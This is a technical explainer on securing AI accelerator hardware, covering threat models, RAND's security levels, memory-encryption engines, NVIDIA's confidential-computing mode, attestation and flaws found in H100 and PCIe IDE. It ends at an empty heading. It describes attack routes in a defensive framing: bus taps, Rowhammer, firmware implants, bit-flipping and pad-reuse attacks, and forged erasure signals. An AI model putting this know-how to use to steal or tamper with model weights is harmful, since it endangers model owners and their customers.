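# Securing AI hardware with encryption, anomaly detection and automated response

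## What an AI accelerator holds and who might attack it

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic for training and running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), but Google's Tensor Processing Units and Amazon's Trainium do the same job. An accelerator plugs into a host, which is a server with its own CPU and operating system. In a cloud, the host also has a hypervisor, a program that divides one server into several virtual machines. Many AI companies rent this equipment, so their models run on machines that other people own, repair and are able to open up.

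Securing AI hardware means keeping AI models, and the data customers send them, safe from anyone who can reach the machines. Engineers encrypt the data, check a machine's identity and software before trusting it with keys (attestation), watch the running machine for tampering and misuse, and decide what happens when an alarm fires. Much of the published research deals with NVIDIA, whose GPUs make up about 92 per cent of the accelerator market, according to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a Georgia Tech paper on model theft.

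### The path from disk to compute unit

A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, which can take up terabytes for the largest models. A careful owner encrypts this file on disk. When a service starts, the host reads the file into its memory and copies it to the accelerator over PCIe, the link between the two. The accelerator keeps the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory inside the same package as the chip. The weights stay there while the service runs, and the compute units read them again for every piece of text the model produces. A model too large for one GPU is split across several, which exchange results over NVLink, NVIDIA's link between GPUs.

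An ordinary server encrypts model weights only on disk. The weights are in plaintext in host memory, on the PCIe bus and in HBM, and a thief who captures the raw bytes can interpret them without a description of their layout. Jain and colleagues attribute this to serving software such as PyTorch and vLLM, which stores weights in large contiguous blocks and reads them in a predictable order, so the boundaries between layers are visible in the data. They cite Hermes, an earlier attack in which an observer on the PCIe bus reconstructed a neural network without loss from the captured traffic alone.

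NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode blocks the host's access to protected GPU memory and encrypts the traffic to and from it. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists three GPU generations with this mode: Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. The mode also requires a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the CPU, a region whose contents the hardware shields from the rest of the machine and from its administrator. Intel and AMD both sell CPUs that can run a whole virtual machine inside a TEE, which is then called a confidential virtual machine (CVM). According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), each CVM gets its own temporary key, and an encryption engine in the CPU's memory controller encrypts whatever the CVM writes to memory and decrypts it when the CPU reads it back.

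The GPU cannot read that encrypted memory, so the data must reach it another way, described in NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). Software in the CVM encrypts the data with a key it shares with the GPU and puts the result in a bounce buffer, a staging area in ordinary memory that anyone on the host can read. The GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks it, and decrypts it into protected memory. Commands to the GPU's control processor are also encrypted, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). NVLink traffic is encrypted on Blackwell but not on Hopper.

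Accounts conflict on whether HBM is encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says Blackwell's B100 encrypts its HBM. Nine months later, Jain and colleagues wrote that HBM on both Hopper and Blackwell holds plaintext behind access control, because encrypting every read would slow the chip too much. Their account looks more likely. When the earlier paper appeared, no cloud offered a B100 in confidential mode, so its claim was not based on a test. The white paper's description of what Blackwell adds covers NVLink encryption and a faster way to encrypt PCIe, but does not mention HBM. A defender should assume that anyone who gets past the access control or into the package can read the weights in HBM and in the compute units.

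### The cryptography in plain words

AES-GCM encrypts each message on the PCIe link with a 256-bit key that both ends share. It also computes a short authentication tag from the ciphertext and the key. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two differ, which protects integrity (nobody altered the data). Without the tag, an attacker could blindly flip bits in the ciphertext and corrupt a few weights unnoticed. Each message also uses a different 96-bit number, the initialisation vector, so the same data never encrypts to the same ciphertext twice. In NVIDIA's design, each end keeps its own count of this number to ensure freshness (this is the latest version), so an old message that an attacker records and replays has the wrong count and fails the check.

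Nertney and Mandakolathur call the tag a digital signature, but the term is loose because either end could have made the tag. A true digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps one private and publishes the other, so anyone can check the signature but only the signer can produce it. NVIDIA signs its firmware this way. Firmware is the low-level software that starts and runs a device beneath the operating system, and the GPU loads none without a valid signature.

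That chain of checks begins at the root of trust, the fixed hardware and key that every later check assumes are trustworthy. In the H100, NVIDIA's Hopper GPU, Gu and colleagues traced the root of trust to an identity key that NVIDIA burns into each chip during manufacture and that only a security processor on the GPU can read. Attestation, the signed report of what a machine is and what it has loaded, depends on that key.

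A working chip still leaks information through its timing, power use and emissions. These leaks are called side channels, and an attacker with good equipment can sometimes use them to recover an encryption key. According to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) with input from 21 experts, today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side-channel attacks, and secret designs make it hard for outside researchers to check. NVIDIA closes one side channel by switching off the GPU's performance counters in confidential mode, because the readings could reveal what the chip is computing. This also means that defenders can't use those readings to watch for misuse.

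### What an attacker can steal, alter or stop

The most important thing an AI accelerator holds is the model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute, argues that the weights embody all the expensive computing, data and research that go into a model. It cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and needs only to pay to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and to know its architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. Jain and colleagues add that a model in service is more exposed than one in training, because its weights no longer change and copies of them sit for long periods in other companies' data centres.

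The size of the file helps the defender up to a point. IAPS observes that nobody can memorise terabytes or pass them on in conversation, as an engineer might with an algorithm, and that so large a transfer is hard to hide. But *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), draft SP 800-239 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that data-centre networks are fast. Size therefore protects a model only where there is a limit on how fast data can leave the building.

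HBM also holds training data while a model is being trained. When the model is in use, HBM holds customers' prompts and the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes to produce an answer. Keys are tiny but give access to everything else. An attacker with the key to the encrypted disk doesn't need access to the accelerator, and one who extracted a GPU's identity key could pass off a fake machine as genuine. Firmware is also on the list because an attacker who controls it controls the device.

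In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the first author of the RAND report, names three harms: theft, malicious modification and sabotage. An attacker can alter weights, data or firmware so that the model gives wrong answers. A faulty chip can do the same without an attacker, a fault known as silent data corruption. An attacker can also stop the service, for instance by sending requests that demand enormous computation or by attacking the power and cooling. Guo and Tomlinson point out that a single failed server can halt a training run of several weeks.

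Existing protections cover these harms unevenly. RAND's security levels deal only with the theft of weights. NVIDIA puts denial of service outside the scope of confidential computing because encryption can't stop an operator from cutting the power.

### Five attackers, by the access they start with

Guo and Tomlinson group the threats and challenges for AI data centres under fourteen headings. Many concern hardware and the people around it: virtual machines, shared tenancy, insiders, supply chains, denial of service, silent data corruption, firmware and accelerators. Others, such as malicious prompts and poor training data, concern the model and its inputs. Their draft, published in July 2026 and open for comment until 25 September, describes threats without scoring their likelihood. It leaves the building, its power and cooling systems and the vetting of staff to a separate project. Sorting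 the hardware threats by the attacker's access is useful because access determines which defences the attacker has to get past.

A co-tenant, another customer of the same cloud, starts with the least access. This customer may break out of a virtual machine into the host, or read data from an earlier job in GPU memory that the operator failed to clear. Researchers have also shown that Rowhammer, which deliberately flips bits in memory, works on GPUs. Jain and colleagues cite TunnelS, an attack that uses a modified driver on another host to copy the contents of HBM through idle PCIe capacity without interrupting the victim's service. They also count another customer's GPU on the same NVLink network as a possible attacker. Operators like to rent out fractions of accelerators, but the confidential modes that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe give each virtual machine whole GPUs. This keeps other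 customers off the chip but gives operators less flexibility.

A host administrator controls the operating system, the hypervisor and the boot firmware. The threat model used by Gu and colleagues assumes the administrator can also rewrite the GPU's firmware and move the GPU from one virtual machine to another. Much of this access runs through the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the motherboard with its own network connection, which technicians use to restart and repair servers remotely. Guo and Tomlinson place firmware among the most significant threats to AI data centres. Researchers have found BMCs that leak passwords or let outsiders take full control. Malicious code in UEFI, the firmware that boots the server, can survive a wiped operating system and a new disk. According to the draft, an attacker can plant such code by breaking into the BMC or by renting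 a whole server without a hypervisor. An ordinary customer who rents such a server could therefore gain an administrator's access to the system of whoever rents it next.

Confidential computing is designed mainly to keep the administrator out. In this mode, NVIDIA's GPUs give the BMC only basic health readings. But the protection is no stronger than the CPU's confidential computing, and Gu and colleagues cite a dozen papers reporting flaws in AMD's and Intel's versions. An attacker who takes over the CVM also gets the GPU's secrets.

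An insider with physical access, such as a technician or a contractor, can attack the hardware without going through the software. Bus analysers, which are common test equipment, can record PCIe traffic, and an interposer placed between a memory module and its socket can record host memory traffic. NVIDIA aims to defeat both methods, but not what it calls sophisticated physical attacks. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the package to probe HBM, which they consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Those obstacles should deter a technician with one chance at one GPU far more than a laboratory with many. Guo and Tomlinson extend the word "insider" to AI agents, which can now act with an employee's access.

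Suppliers handle the machine before its owner does. IAPS is concerned about tampering with cables, cooling and power equipment as well as chips, and Guo and Tomlinson add that intense demand has shortened development cycles and left the supply chain poorly secured. Software can also be compromised before it reaches the owner. In December 2022, attackers got a malicious package, torchtriton, into PyTorch's dependencies. A malicious supplier is the hardest attacker to check for, because the supplier provides the root of trust. A valid signature on NVIDIA firmware shows that it was signed with NVIDIA's key, but the firmware may still be flawed or the key stolen.

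A state intelligence service can take any of these positions, or several at once, and can wait patiently before acting. National security interviewees told RAND that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a count of publicly known cases understates the danger. RAND also warned that a company will find it much harder to defend itself in a country whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets.

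### RAND's Security Levels

RAND sorts attackers by their resources, and its five Security Levels (SL1 to SL5) have become a common way to describe how well an organisation protects its weights. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Whom the system should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attackers who try every target at random | Access control; encryption of stored weights where practical |
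| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Keys in a management system; encryption in transit; guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Narrow software interfaces to the weights; automated anomaly detection; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing; hardware limits on output rate; four independent layers |
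| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; defences against side channels; eight independent layers |

The levels are based on interviews with about thirty experts and on published cases. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed strongly about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the best-resourced states. The lower rows are therefore a reasonable checklist, while the upper rows are informed opinion. RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most operations by such states, and in 2024 it considered that level out of reach. Nevo agreed in a later essay that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against such a state.

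Confidential computing was one of two points on which the experts overwhelmingly agreed. In mid-2024, RAND said it was not yet ready for production. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that by September 2025, Microsoft's and Google's clouds both offered H100s with confidential computing in production. But Jain and colleagues say most inference still runs without it.

The table below sets the five attackers against the four steps. Its entries are design aims.

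| Attacker | Encrypt | Attest | Detect | Respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-tenant | Makes captured link traffic useless; access control guards HBM | Exposes firmware that an earlier customer changed | Looks for odd memory and link activity | Suspend the customer's job and isolate the machine |
| Host administrator | Main defence: the host handles only ciphertext | Denies the model key to a machine with altered firmware or the protection switched off | Sends logs where the administrator cannot edit them | Withhold further keys; nothing prevents a power cut |
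| Insider with physical access | Defeats taps on PCIe and host memory, but not a probe in HBM | Catches a swapped device, but not a passive tap | Senses an opened case or a disturbed link | Erase the keys |
| Supplier | Little help if the flaw is inside the chip | Main defence, as far as the supplier's own signing key is sound | Compares behaviour with that of a known good chip | Quarantine the affected equipment |
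| State service | Rules out the cheap routes | Forces it to compromise a supplier or steal a key | Raises its risk of exposure | Limits how much it takes before shutdown |

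## Encrypting memory and the links between chips

Data in memory is harder to protect than encrypted messages on a link. A message is in transit only briefly, and both ends can number their messages so they can reject old ones. But a chip may read a block of memory long after writing it, in any order, and it has little room of its own to record what each block should contain. CPU designers found a way to protect memory despite these limits, and researchers have adapted it to accelerators. NVIDIA's GPUs instead encrypt data that crosses the links and rely on access control for the memory inside the package.

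### How a memory encryption engine works

A memory encryption engine is a circuit between a processor and its memory chips. In the standard design, which Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020) describe in *MgX*, the engine holds a secret key on the chip. Every 64-byte block of memory has a version number, which goes up by one each time the processor writes to that block. To encrypt a block, the engine joins the block's address to its version number and encrypts the pair with AES. This produces a string of random-looking bits known as a one-time pad. The engine then combines the pad with the data by XOR, an operation that flips each data bit wherever the pad has a 1:

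*ciphertext = data XOR AES(key, address and version)*

To read the block, the engine restores the data by computing the same pad and applying it again. The pad doesn't depend on the data, so the engine can prepare it while the memory chip is still fetching the block. Xuan, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*, contrast this with the simplest way to use AES, which encrypts the data directly. Direct encryption turns equal pieces of data into equal ciphertexts, so an observer can see patterns without the key. With pads, equal data gives different ciphertexts in different blocks, because the address differs, and on successive writes, because the version number changes.

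The engine also stores an authentication tag for each block and checks it on every read, as the receiver of a PCIe message does:

*tag = hash(second key, ciphertext, address and version)*

Because the tag includes the address, an attacker can't move a valid block to another place.

The tag alone doesn't ensure freshness. The version numbers don't all fit on a CPU, so they sit in the same exposed memory as the data. An attacker can copy a block, its version number and its tag, wait until the processor has overwritten all three, and put the old copies back. The old tag matches the old data, so the check succeeds.

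The defence is a tree of hashes, called a Merkle tree. The engine hashes the version numbers in small groups, then hashes those results in groups, and continues until only one value, the root, is left. The root stays on the chip, where the attacker can't change it. If the attacker restores an old version number, it won't match the hashes above it. The tree needs to cover only the version numbers, because each tag already ties the data to its version.

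All this bookkeeping uses memory bandwidth. Intel's SGX, an earlier CPU design that protects single programs, keeps a 56-bit version number for every 64-byte block. Hua and colleagues put the storage and bandwidth overhead of those numbers alone at 11 per cent. An 8-byte tag per block adds another 12.5 per cent. The tree adds more. A tree that groups eight entries at a time would need ten levels to cover the 268 million blocks in 16 gigabytes of memory. Engines keep recently checked values in a small cache so that they rarely have to climb the whole tree, but caching helps a program that streams through gigabytes of weights less than it helps an ordinary program.

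### What an engine loses without integrity or freshness

Without tags, an attacker can make precise changes to encrypted data. In counter mode, the scheme described above, flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the data. An attacker who knows where a weight is stored could reverse its sign without knowing its value or the key. Designers are still tempted to drop the tags or the tree to save bandwidth.

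Without freshness, an attacker can restore old data, such as the weights a model had before an update. Restoring an old version number can also break secrecy, because the engine's next write to that block will reuse a pad. XORing the two ciphertexts made with that pad cancels it and leaves the XOR of the two pieces of data, so anyone who knows one piece can work out the other.

The protection of host memory matters for GPUs because model weights pass through it on their way to the accelerator. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode depends on Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, CPU features that encrypt whole virtual machines without version numbers or an integrity tree. Interposer attacks on host memory exploit this omission.

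### Cutting the cost for neural networks

A neural-network accelerator is far more predictable than a CPU, which must run any program, including one that may write to any address at any time. The accelerator works through a model layer by layer, moves data in large pieces and follows a schedule set in advance. Hua and colleagues used this predictability in MgX to eliminate both the stored version numbers and the tree.

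In MgX, the accelerator calculates version numbers from a few counters on the chip, such as one for the current input and one for the current model. The weights don't change during inference, so they can all share one version number. Their pads still differ because each pad also depends on the address. The version number must be different each time the chip writes to the same address, or pads would repeat. The number the chip calculates for a read must match the one it used for the latest write to that address, or the data would not decrypt. An attacker outside the chip can't tamper with the counters, so the version numbers no longer need the tree to protect them.

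MgX also attaches one tag to each large object the accelerator moves, rather than to each 64-byte block. Hua and colleagues tested the design with ChaiDNN, an open-source accelerator from the chip maker Xilinx. They measured an overhead of less than 1 per cent for both inference and training, compared with 20 to 30 per cent for general-purpose protection. In *GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020), much the same team built a related design on a reprogrammable chip. They reported that encryption slowed inference by about 3 per cent and that the data stayed secret even if the host sent malicious instructions.

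Other groups have tried different ways to reduce the overhead. Xuan and colleagues describe TNPU, which generates version numbers in an on-chip cache, and SEAL, which leaves the less critical data unencrypted. Securator combines the tags of all the blocks in a layer into one, so the accelerator fetches far fewer tags.

*SeDA*, by Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2025), builds on Securator's idea and corrects two faults in it. One fault comes from combining tags by XOR, which gives the same result in any order. If each block's tag depends only on its ciphertext, an attacker can swap blocks within a layer without changing the combined tag, and the accelerator then computes with misplaced data. SeDA prevents this by including each block's address, version, layer and position in its tag.

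The other fault occurs when the blocks that carry tags don't line up with the tiles, the pieces an accelerator cuts a layer into so that each fits in on-chip memory. The accelerator then checks some data twice or raises a false alarm. This can happen because neighbouring tiles often overlap, and the next layer may cut the same data into tiles of another shape. SeDA searches for a block size that suits both layers. The 2026 follow-up replaces the search with a short calculation, taking the greatest common divisor of the overlapping and non-overlapping lengths along each dimension. If tiles 12 units wide overlap by 4, for example, the two lengths are 4 and 8, and a block 4 units wide fits both.

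The SeDA team simulated a server chip (Google's first TPU) and an edge chip (a Samsung phone processor) running 13 neural networks. On the server chip, SGX-style protection with 64-byte blocks increased memory traffic by 30 per cent, MgX-style protection by 12.5 per cent and SeDA by 0.12 per cent. The table gives the slowdown compared with an unprotected chip.

| Protection | Server chip | Edge chip |
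|---|---|---|
| SGX-style, 64-byte blocks | 22.0% | 21.1% |
| SGX-style, 512-byte blocks | 8.5% | 5.8% |
| MgX-style, 64-byte blocks | 10.9% | 11.0% |
| MgX-style, 512-byte blocks | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| SeDA | Under 1% | Almost none |

MgX performs worse in SeDA's tests than in its own paper, probably because SeDA used fixed blocks of 64 or 512 bytes, while the original MgX fits each tag to a whole object. In both papers, general-purpose protection reduces a neural-network accelerator's speed by a fifth or more, and knowing the schedule in advance avoids nearly all of that loss.

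SeDA's savings come with a delay in checking data. The accelerator can confirm a layer's combined tag only after reading the whole layer, and a single tag for the whole model only at the end of inference. Until then it computes with unchecked data, so a safe system would have to withhold the output until the check succeeds.

### The limits of the research designs

Encryption engines also take up space on the chip. One AES operation covers only 16 bytes, so Securator uses four engines for each 64-byte block. Xuan and colleagues found that an engine that finishes 16 bytes every clock cycle is 26 times larger than one that takes 336 cycles.

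SeDA tries to avoid the extra engines by computing one pad per block and XORing it with a different round key for each 16-byte piece. Round keys are intermediate keys that AES derives from the main key. Using the same pad for every piece would be unsafe because neural-network data contains many zeros. An attacker could assume that the most common ciphertext in a block stands for zero. That ciphertext would be the pad itself, and the attacker could use it to decrypt the rest of the block.

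The follow-up defends this by arguing that a random-looking pad still looks random after an XOR with a fixed secret. That is true of each pad alone, but an attacker sees several pads from the same block. If two neighbouring pieces are both zero, XORing their ciphertexts cancels the shared pad and leaves the XOR of two round keys. In AES-128, the XOR of two consecutive round keys is enough to recover the main key, because every step in deriving them is public and reversible. The follow-up uses random combinations of round keys, which makes the calculation harder, but what remains after the XOR still depends only on the key, so the zeros that defeat a shared pad also threaten SeDA's remedy. A designer could still use SeDA's tags, which account for the savings in traffic, with ordinary AES engines, though these would take more chip area.

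Scale is another difficulty, because the simulated server chip reads memory at 20 gigabytes a second, while an H100 reads its HBM at about 3 terabytes a second. A fast AES engine running at one gigahertz handles 16 gigabytes a second, so an H100 would need close to 200 of them to keep up. No one has tested whether the savings would hold on such a chip running a large language model. The designs also assume that the accelerator is secure, and they leave out side channels such as power use.

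### NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode

NVIDIA's mode divides GPU memory into a large compute protected region and a small unprotected one. Data inside the protected region is in plaintext, so the GPU can compute at full speed. A firewall on the PCIe side stops the host from reading the region. Once a compute unit has accessed protected memory, the hardware blocks it from any memory outside the region, so a faulty or malicious program can't simply write the weights somewhere the host can read them.

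Bulk data can enter or leave the protected region only through the copy engines, which are circuits that move data and have their own AES hardware. They handle the GPU's end of the bounce buffer (also called a staging buffer) by decrypting incoming weights into the protected region and encrypting results before they leave it.

Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, worked out how the keys for this traffic are created. When the mode starts, the driver in the CVM opens a session with the GPU's system processor, which manages the GPU as a whole. They perform a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which each sends the other a public value and both arrive at the same secret. An eavesdropper can't calculate the secret from the values sent. The driver relies on the GPU's certificates to confirm its identity, because the exchange doesn't prove who is at the other end. Both sides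 then derive 44 session keys from the shared secret.

| Part of the GPU | What its keys protect | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| System processor | Commands and replies (2), memory transfers (2), reports of memory faults (2) | 6 |
| Secure processor | Data and command tags, with separate pairs for user programs, drivers and memory erasure | 6 |
| Copy engines | Bulk data through eight engines, with separate keys for each direction and for user programs and drivers | 32 |

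Separate keys limit the damage if one leaks. A key for data going to the GPU can't decrypt data coming back, and a user program's key can't authenticate a driver's commands. The secure processor, a small controller that NVIDIA designed for this mode, also switches the mode on and erases memory. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the GPU stores its keys where the hypervisor can't access them and destroys them when the CVM shuts down or the GPU resets.

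A copy engine can serve several channels, or queues of work, at once. These channels share the engine's keys, but each keeps its own count of initialisation vectors. A vector must never repeat under the same key, even across channels, because AES-GCM would then reuse a pad, as the memory engines above would. The number of secure channels is also limited. For Hopper, NVIDIA caps CUDA contexts (roughly, programs using GPUs at once) at 18 across the system.

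NVIDIA also provides a development mode, which keeps the encryption but turns the performance counters back on. The counters reopen a side channel, so an owner should not send keys to a production machine in that mode.

### What the H100 analysis found

Most of this system is closed source. NVIDIA publishes the code for its kernel drivers, but not for the GPU's firmware or for CUDA, the software through which programs use the GPU. Gu and colleagues modified the open drivers to record their traffic, intercepted CUDA's calls to its encryption library, and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents. They used a server with AMD processors and eight H100s, but tested one GPU at a time because the server did not support the mode across several GPUs.

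The researchers first checked how much of the GPU the host could still read. A GPU has control registers, small storage locations for its settings and status, which the host normally reads through a 16-megabyte window on the PCIe bus. They read the entire window in 4-byte steps, which took more than four million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94 per cent of reads returned a value and 80.25 per cent returned an error. With the mode on, 99.78 per cent returned zero and 0.19 per cent returned an error. The other 1,042 reads, or 0.02 per cent, returned something else.

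This is good evidence that the firewall works, though a register that reads as zero may be protected or may not exist. The scan also covered only reads, so it can't show which registers a host could change. NVIDIA leaves some registers open so that operators can manage the GPU, but it has not published what most of them do. Gu and colleagues asked the company to explain the registers that remain visible.

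They then followed six paths that data takes between the CVM and the GPU.

| Path | What it carries | What the host can see or change | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands to the system processor | Driver requests and replies | Message headers and queue positions, in plaintext | Encrypt them along with the commands |
| Transfers through the system processor | Small reads and writes of protected memory | Timing that reveals large transfers | Make every request take equal time, or add random delays |
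| Memory faults | Reports of invalid memory accesses | A pointer that moves when a fault occurs | None; the risk is low |
| Unified memory | Pages that move between CPU and GPU | The secure processor's command queue and completion signals | Encrypt both |
| Memory erasure | Orders to wipe freed memory | The orders, and completion signals the host can alter | Stronger protection for the channel |
| CUDA | Weights, user data and programs | Unknown, because the software is closed | None |

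The clearest problem is in the commands to the system processor. The driver encrypts the commands but leaves their headers and the queue positions readable in shared memory. An attacker on the host can find them quickly, because the table that lists their locations begins with its own address. The attacker scans memory one page at a time until a page's first entry matches the page's address. The headers show when the driver sends a command, and the attacker can often tell the type of a command that is long enough to fill several slots. By changing the queue positions, the attacker may also be able to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands.

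Timing leaks less information. Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 transfers during the life of one CVM. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took visibly longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so the host can tell large transfers from small ones but learns nothing directly about their contents.

Unified memory is better protected than readers might conclude from its row in the table. Normally, the driver writes commands into a buffer that both the CPU and GPU can read, then moves a pointer to signal that work is waiting. In confidential mode, the secure processor first sets up 16 pairs of channels inside protected memory. Each pair alternates between a fixed step that decrypts the next batch of commands and a second step that runs it. Only the setup commands pass through shared memory unencrypted, and they carry authentication tags. An attacker could point the secure processor at a forged command, but the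 processor would reject it because it lacks a valid tag.

The completion signals for memory erasure have no such check, because the secure processor can decrypt data but not encrypt it. An attacker on the host could forge a signal so that the driver treats memory as erased when it is not. Gu and colleagues did not demonstrate such an attack. They noticed that newer drivers create an encryption key for erasure commands but never use it, and suggest that NVIDIA may be preparing a fix.

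None of these findings exposes a model's weights. But the weights travel by the CUDA path, which the researchers could examine least. They saw CUDA request the right keys and call the encryption library, but could only infer the rest. The plaintext headers show that Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper is too broad in claiming that any request or response entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted, although the claim may well hold for weights and prompts. Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team. Their paper, presented at the MLSys conference in 2026, doesn't include a reply from the company.

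### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

The three generations differ mostly in how they protect traffic between GPUs. On an H100 server, NVLink traffic passes through four switch chips, and an attacker who tapped those chips or the wires could read or alter the traffic.

The first software releases for Hopper's confidential mode gave each CVM only one GPU. A later option, Protected PCIe, assigns all eight GPUs and four switches in a server to one CVM, which keeps other customers off the NVLink network. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA left the traffic between the GPUs unencrypted to preserve performance. An owner who runs a large model on Hopper therefore has to trust whoever can open the server.

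Blackwell also encrypts NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs in one CVM. Gu and colleagues explain how the GPUs can exchange data without reading each other's protected regions. Each pair shares keys. The sender encrypts the data into the small unprotected part of its own memory, and the receiver copies it and decrypts it into its protected region.

NVIDIA announced Rubin in January 2026 as its first platform to extend confidential computing to a whole rack, covering CPUs, GPUs and NVLink. This is NVIDIA's own claim, and Rubin has not had the independent testing that the H100 has had.

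| | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host to GPU | Encrypted, through staging buffers | Encrypted, through staging buffers; hardware ready for direct access | Protected, according to NVIDIA |
| GPU to GPU (NVLink) | Not encrypted | Encrypted | Protected, according to NVIDIA |
| HBM | Plaintext behind access control | Probably the same | Not stated in the announcement |
| Largest protected group | 8 GPUs | 8 GPUs | A rack of 72 GPUs |

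NVIDIA's white paper doesn't settle the dispute over whether Blackwell encrypts HBM. It mentions keys that "encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", but this more likely refers to encrypting data on its way in and out, because the same sentence applies to Hopper, which computes on plaintext in HBM. The paper's goals for physical security name only PCIe and the host's DDR memory as places where a tap should reveal nothing, which also suggests that HBM holds plaintext.

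### Direct encrypted access over PCIe

Staging buffers slow transfers because software must encrypt and copy everything an extra time. They also require programmers to decide which data to protect, and anything the programmers miss stays in plaintext, as the headers on the H100 did.

Two newer standards are meant to remove the staging buffer. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts and authenticates PCIe traffic in hardware. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how a CVM comes to trust a device and when it stops. The CVM first checks the GPU's identity and firmware. If it accepts the GPU, the CPU lets the GPU read and write the CVM's private memory directly. Packets from a trusted device carry a special marker, and the CPU's memory-management hardware checks that the device uses only memory assigned to it.

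Command queues and their headers could then stay in private memory, where the host cannot read them. However, the CVM has to trust the GPU more, because a compromised GPU with direct access may be able to read parts of the CVM's memory beyond what the CVM would send it through a staging buffer. This makes it more important to check the GPU's firmware beforehand.

The CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support the new standards. Blackwell has the hardware, but Gu and colleagues found from the release notes for NVIDIA's 590 driver that both Hopper and Blackwell still used staging buffers. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added the system's first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication, with more to follow in later releases. Buyers should check whether direct access works in the whole system on offer, because they can't tell from the GPU's data sheet.

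IDE has flaws of its own. In December 2025 PCI-SIG, the industry body that maintains the PCIe standard, disclosed three weaknesses in the specification:

- CVE-2025-9612: a missing check allows an attacker to reorder packets, so the receiver may act on stale data.
- CVE-2025-9613: the receiver doesn't fully clear a request that has timed out, and may later accept the wrong data as the answer to another request with the same label.
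- CVE-2025-9614: the receiver doesn't fully clear old packets when a connection is reset or changes keys, and may process them afterwards.

The three flaws undermine integrity and freshness, the properties that memory engines need tags and trees to protect, but they don't break the cipher. PCI-SIG rated them low severity, partly because an attacker needs physical or low-level access to the link. But IDE is meant to stop attackers with that access, so anyone planning to rely on it should ask each supplier whether the CPU, GPU and switches include the fixes.

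## Checking a machine before giving it the model key

Encryption protects a model only if the right machine holds the keys at the other end. A dishonest host could connect a program that imitates a GPU, or a real GPU with altered firmware, and receive the weights over a properly encrypted link. So the model's owner withholds the decryption key until the machine has proved what it is and what software it has loaded. The proof starts when the GPU powers on and checks its own firmware.

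### Secure boot

In secure boot, each stage of firmware verifies the maker's signature on the next stage before running it. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the sequence for the H100, partly from a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer:

1. On boards that have one, a separate controller made by Microchip checks the firmware of the GPU's foundation security processor. That processor's boot ROM, which nobody can rewrite, checks it too.
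2. The driver in the CVM puts two firmware images for the system processor into ordinary memory. It sends the foundation processor the address of the first image, with its hash, public key and signature.
3. The foundation processor copies the first image, verifies the signature and lets the image run.
4. The first image copies the second into GPU memory, verifies it and starts the system processor.
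5. The system processor starts the secure processor, which sets up confidential mode.

Steps 3 and 4 copy each image before checking it because the host can rewrite the original in ordinary memory at any moment. The last step happens inside the chip, where the researchers couldn't observe it.

Secure boot blocks unsigned firmware, but a remote owner can't see that the check took place. Secure boot also accepts an old version with a known flaw if its signature is valid. The owner therefore needs evidence of exactly which firmware is running.

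### Five certificates and a revocation check

That evidence depends on the identity key that NVIDIA burns into each chip. During boot, the GPU combines this key with hashes of its firmware to derive a second key pair, called the attestation key. Any change in the measured firmware therefore produces a different attestation key. The GPU signs its reports with the private half, and a chain of five certificates links the public half to NVIDIA.

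| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | GPU | Holds the public key for checking reports; the GPU's identity key signs it |
| Device identity | GPU | Identifies one individual chip |
| Provisioner | Driver | Signs the device identity certificate |
| Model | Driver | Links the provisioner to NVIDIA's root |
| Root | Driver, then replaced | NVIDIA's own key, the end of the chain |

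The verifier is a program that checks the evidence. It discards the root certificate it receives from the driver and uses its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false root and a matching false chain. It then checks each signature in turn.

The verifier also asks NVIDIA's online status service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. A signature made with a stolen key is mathematically valid, so the verifier can reject it only if NVIDIA has revoked the certificate. The host controls the server's network connection and can block the reply, so a verifier inside the server must treat a missing reply as a failure.

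### The report and the reference values

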